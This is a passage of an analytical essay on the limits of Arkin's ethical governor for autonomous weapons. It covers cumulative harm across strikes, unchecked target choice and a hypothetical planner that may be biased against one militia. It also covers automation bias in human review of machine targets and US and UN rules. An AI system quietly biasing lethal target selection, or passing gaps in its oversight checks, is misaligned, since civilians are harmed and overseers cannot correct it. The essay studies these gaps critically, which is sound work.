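If *e* and *m* are both 5% and only a quarter of the errors are shared, the rate is 1.4%, nearly six times the 0.25% it would be if the errors were completely independent. Improving the governor's own reasoning can't bring the rate below 1.25%, because the shared errors alone account for that much.

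Arkin's group planned to check the planner's judgment against outside intelligence but had not settled how to do so. The group described the governor as drawing on "any available" additional information, which makes the outside check optional. A drone that receives no reports about a truck can attack based on its own sensors alone.

The group could have made the check compulsory by requiring at least one piece of evidence that did not come from the drone. But jamming cuts a drone off from outside reports as well as from its pilot, so the drone would have to hold fire in the conditions where armies most want autonomy.

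Outside sources can also share an error. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. CIA officers looking for a Yugoslav arms agency had worked out the wrong location for it. The databases that should have exposed the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address, and none of the several offices that reviewed the target caught the error. A drone could make a similar mistake if an analyst's "independent" report that a truck was military was based on video from the drone's own camera.

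The best reply is that the governor also uses facts that the controller ignores. In the funeral demonstration, it used the law, the mission boundaries and the surroundings, none of which had affected the proposal.

The governor does leave the planner's judgment about who or what the target is unexamined, but it checks where the target is and what the orders say. The unexamined identification is the more serious issue, because a wrong label can cause every later check to be applied to the wrong person.

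### Why this target and not another?

The governor tests whether an attack on the proposed target is acceptable, not whether another target would have been better or whether attacking anything would help.

The governor also takes the target's military value as given. In the demonstrations, the necessity value of 2 described the mission area more than the convoy. A convoy carrying shells would have received the same number as one carrying tents, so the governor would have permitted the same civilian harm in attacking either.

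The law requires more. Additional Protocol I allows attacks on objects only if they contribute effectively to military action and their destruction offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A bridge may meet that test on Monday and fail it on Thursday, after the enemy has withdrawn from the area, but a number that somebody entered on Monday stays the same.

Article 57(3) also requires an attacker who can choose between several military objectives offering a similar advantage to choose the one expected to endanger civilians least. Suppose a drone recognises two similar convoys, one beside a taxi and the other on an empty road ten kilometres away. Its planner proposes the convoy beside the taxi because reaching it takes less fuel. The harm to the people in the taxi counts as low, so the governor allows the attack. It cannot identify the other convoy as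 an alternative because it receives one target at a time. The United States has never ratified the protocol, but many of its allies have.

US military doctrine divides targeting into six phases, which shows how much happens before a governor would receive anything:

| Phase | What people decide | What the governor does |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | What the commander wants to achieve | Nothing |
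| Target development | Which targets would serve that aim, and in what order | Nothing |
| Capabilities analysis | Which weapons would work, and with what side effects | Chooses a weapon and release point |
| Commander's decision | Which targets to attack, and with which forces | Nothing |
| Mission planning and execution | Whether the target is still there and still lawful | Checks the label, the prohibitions and the obligations |
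| Assessment | Whether the attack worked | Nothing, though the ethical adaptor compares the harm with the forecast |

Roff's concern is with the empty rows. In Arkin's design, people do that work. A commander defines the mission, draws the kill zones and writes the obligations, so the robot never decides what the war is for. In a published debate on whether to ban such weapons, Arkin also limited them to tasks where "bounded morality" applies, meaning moral standards for the situations a system was designed for, such as guarding a perimeter in a demilitarised zone. There, the reason for choosing a target is nearly always that somebody has crossed the line, and the person who drew the line has already supplied that reason.

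Arkin reported that participants in his opinion survey found robots most acceptable for reconnaissance and least acceptable for crowd control, which depends almost entirely on picking out the right person.

The reply looks even stronger for the prototype, because the people who wrote the orders had done all the reasoning about priorities and the crude controller had done none that a governor could examine.

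That defence weakens as planners improve. Suppose an army replaces that controller with software that analyses weeks of enemy movements and predicts that attacking one depot will stop an offensive. The order is "enemy depots must be engaged". The governor would test the depot as it would any other, even if the software's prediction were baseless. The attack would be lawful only if the depot really offered a military advantage, and only the software that proposed the attack would have assessed that.

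Matthias also points out that people sometimes refuse an order because of its purpose, even when they can't name a rule it breaks. In the interview with Reisener and Lehr, he cites soldiers in the Arab Spring who would not shoot at their fellow citizens, and says that a machine would have fired. A governor would also withhold fire if its rules protected demonstrators. But a government that wanted to shoot them would control both keys needed to change those rules.

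The criticism that the governor leaves the planner's judgment unexamined therefore holds here, but how much it matters depends on who picks the targets. It matters little for a robot guarding a fence and much more when software writes the target list. Nothing in the governor would show an operator that a robot had moved from the first kind of work to the second.

### Harm that builds up over several attacks

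Arkin conceded in his 2007 report that actions can each be permissible but unethical in combination. The ten convoys, each with a taxi beside it, were a simple case that a running total of expected deaths would solve. Some sequences are harder because no single attack has any victims to add to the total.

Suppose a river divides a town from its hospital, and enemy supplies cross the river by three bridges. The drone's orders require it to attack supply bridges, and it does so at night, when they are empty. Let *H* be the civilian deaths that follow from destroying a set of bridges. People can still reach the hospital as long as one bridge stands, so:

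*H*(any one bridge) = *H*(any two bridges) = 0

*H*(all three bridges) = 40

The 40 are patients who die over the following month because they can't get across. The governor's estimator counts only the people and buildings within reach of each blast, so it forecasts zero deaths for each of the three blasts, and the running total is also zero.

An estimator that counted indirect harm could catch this without examining the whole sequence. By the time the drone proposed the third attack, two bridges would already be down, and the added harm would be:

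*H*(all three) − *H*(the first two) = 40 − 0 = 40

The governor could then block the third attack if its data included the first two attacks and the purpose of the bridges. But if three drones attacked at the same time, each one's governor would register the other two bridges as standing and forecast no harm. The drones would need to share their plans, and the published design has no channel for that.

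A second problem concerns the military benefit. Destroying one bridge may achieve very little, because the enemy can send its trucks over the other two. The officer who rated each bridge a 4 was probably thinking of the benefit of destroying all three. The governor then weighs the benefit of the whole plan against the harm from one part of it, which biases every test towards attacking. And if it blocks the third attack, the drone has already destroyed two bridges with almost no military benefit, so the plan should be judged before the first attack.

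When the United Kingdom and Germany joined Additional Protocol I, both declared that they understood the military advantage of an attack to mean the advantage expected from the attack as a whole. A component that tests each weapon release separately can't measure that advantage.

A defender can point to the commander, who plans the mission and ought to notice that the town has only three bridges. This is a real safeguard if the drone attacks only bridges the commander chose. The ethical adaptor, which a defender can also cite, would not help, because most of the patients would die weeks after the drone landed and nobody would report their deaths to the adaptor as the result of an air attack.

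This part of the charge succeeds most clearly, and it is the part Arkin himself accepted. The remedy belongs mostly with the planner, since it sequences the attacks and is the only component that has the whole sequence before the robot starts.

### Attacks and protective acts that nobody proposes

The governor misses attacks that the controller fails to propose. It also can't add a protective act, and this omission fits poorly with the principle behind the design.

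Suppose a robot is clearing the cellars in Walzer's example and its controller proposes to throw a grenade. The governor can allow the grenade, change the weapon or the aim, or withhold the attack. It can't make the robot shout a warning first, as the soldiers did. So the governor could carry out a search meant to implement double intention and still omit the warning, which Walzer used to illustrate the principle.

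The law sometimes requires the shout. Additional Protocol I calls for effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. An engineer could bring this within the governor's reach by writing a prohibition with the condition:

CiviliansMayBeAffected ∧ WarningPossible ∧ ¬WarningGiven

The governor would then block the grenade until the robot had shouted a warning. The planner would still have to work out that the robot needed to shout, but the refusal notification would include the missing warning as the reason.

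This works for any protective act that goes with an attack, but not for those that stand alone. If the robot finds a wounded child in an empty house, or sees a family walking towards a minefield, no attack is pending and the governor has nothing to withhold. The intervening governor that Arkin's group built for health care shows that software can start such acts, but the armed version has no equivalent.

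What the planner leaves out can also reveal something about what it proposes. Suppose a drone recognises 40 enemy convoys during a campaign, 20 from each of two allied militias, and has time to attack only 20 of them. Its planner proposes 18 attacks on one militia and 2 on the other. Every attack satisfies the rules. If the planner were choosing at random, a split at least that lopsided against the first militia would occur about once in 3.8 million campaigns:

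[C(20,18) × C(20,2) + C(20,19) × C(20,1) + 1] / C(40,20) ≈ 1 / 3,800,000

There may be a good reason, such as the first militia being closer to a town, or the software may have learned to react to a flag. Somebody should ask which it is, but the governor's record of proposals won't prompt anyone to, because it doesn't include the convoys that the drone flew past.

Logging every target the robot recognised, and whether the planner proposed attacking it, would fix this with little effort and no change to the governor's logic. Engineers could use the log after a mission to find neglected attacks and lopsided choices, though not in time to prevent them.

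The other components help less with this objection than with others, because neither the responsibility advisor nor the ethical adaptor detects a missed attack. Arkin can fairly answer that he set out to restrain a weapon and that missing an attack is usually the safer mistake. This is a good defence of the governor, but in making it he concedes that the governor leaves the planner's judgment unexamined.

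### When people review a machine's targets

Armies often respond to worries about target selection by having a person approve each target. That person is in much the same position as the governor, since both receive a proposal and accept or reject it. How human reviewers perform is therefore some evidence of how much a veto can achieve.

The most careful experiments on automation bias come from outside war. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task, with or without an automated aid. When the aid missed an event, students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though other instruments showed it was wrong.

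In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with help from a computer or another person. People who knew a little about AI over-relied on the computer most, and those who knew more did so less. Training may therefore help, though a short course could leave officers with just enough knowledge to be most prone to over-reliance. The participants were not targeting officers with lives at stake, so the results show a tendency but not how strong it would be in war.

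Reports from armed forces are mostly about speed. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that an American operator could approve about 80 targets an hour with the Maven system, compared with 30 without it. That leaves 45 seconds for each target instead of two minutes. The rate alone doesn't show whether the software has taken over clerical work, which would be harmless, or displaced the operator's thinking, which would be dangerous.

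According to +972 Magazine, which relied on unnamed intelligence officers, Israel's Lavender system marked up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a bombing, mainly to check that the person was a man. The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described the software as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

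If the officers' account is accurate, the review was weak as much because of what they checked as because of how long they took. A reviewer who confirms only that the target is a man will catch any woman the system marked, but will always approve a male teacher who shares a name with a militant. Suppose 10% of the marked people were wrongly marked, as the officers' own sample suggested, and one in twenty of those people were women. The review would reduce the error rate from 10% to about 9.5%. Extending it from 20 seconds to 20 minutes would not reduce the rate further if the officers still checked only the target's sex.

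Matthias expected something like this when he told Reisener and Lehr that the human in the loop is a diversion, because armies arrange things so that the person has no interest in contradicting the machine. One of his examples was a robot that returns fire at a muzzle flash within a tenth of a second, too fast for anyone to object. He goes too far in treating every human check as a sham. A commander who questions a target list the day before an attack has time to object, and may have a strong interest in not bombing the wrong building. But his point about incentives is sound. A reviewer who approves a bad target shares the blame with the software, but one who rejects a good target may have to justify the decision alone.

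The legal scholar Heller (2023) argues that critics of autonomous weapons rely on an idealised human who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally. The same point applies to the governor's critics. An infantryman told to attack a convoy doesn't usually learn why his commander chose it, and soldiers would often do no better than the governor at spotting a bad strategic reason. This doesn't make them worse reviewers than software, because they can notice something that nobody wrote a rule for, such as a wedding, and ask about it.

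The evidence shows only that people given a machine's answer tend to look less hard for their own, and that some accept wrong answers that the available information contradicts. No army appears to have published how often its officers reject machine-generated targets, or how often those rejections are correct. Without both figures, a low rejection rate could mean that the software is good or that the officers have stopped checking.

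One way to test the review is to add known errors to the target list. If officers receive 200 targets in an exercise and 10 are mislabeled schools, the number of schools they approve shows how well the review catches such errors. Airports test baggage screeners this way by adding images of bombs to X-ray scans, and the same test would work on a governor.

### What current rules ask about target selection

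The main American policy is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The January 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. Arkin's simulated drone fits that description. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

The directive allows autonomous selection but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define which levels are appropriate. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, with exceptions for uses such as defending a ship against incoming missiles.

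The directive also addresses some of what a governor misses. Weapons must complete their attacks within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask for new instructions. These limits reduce the number of attacks a weapon can make before a person looks again. They would not stop the drone from destroying all three of the town's bridges in one night if all three lay inside the area. The directive does not require a weapon to compare lawful targets or record the ones it passes over, and it leaves such matters to the laws of war and to commanders.

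The UN talks, held by a group of government experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, have not yet produced binding rules. The group's mandate is to work out elements of an agreement by consensus and report to the convention's review conference, scheduled for November 2026. Any government can block consensus, and several major military powers have resisted a new treaty.

The chair's 2025 drafts describe the weapons as systems that can identify or select a target, and engage it, without human intervention in those tasks. The drafts call for human judgment and control suited to the context, and for limits on the types of target and on how long and where a weapon operates. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has asked for stricter rules, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Under that ban, Arkin's drone could not have attacked the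 soldiers at the funeral even if they had been in an empty field instead.

These proposals come closest to examining a planner's judgment when they limit the types of target. The limits set in advance what the planner may choose from. Within a permitted type, such as tanks, the machine would still choose which tank to target.

Both sets of rules also depend on where the machine's work ends. If software lists targets and an operator approves each one, the weapon that attacks them can count as semi-autonomous under the directive, because an operator selected the targets. The directive's special review applies to weapons, so software that only recommends targets can fall outside it. A drone that picks one convoy on its own would need senior officials' approval, but a program that proposes thousands of people for an officer to approve in 20 seconds each might not.
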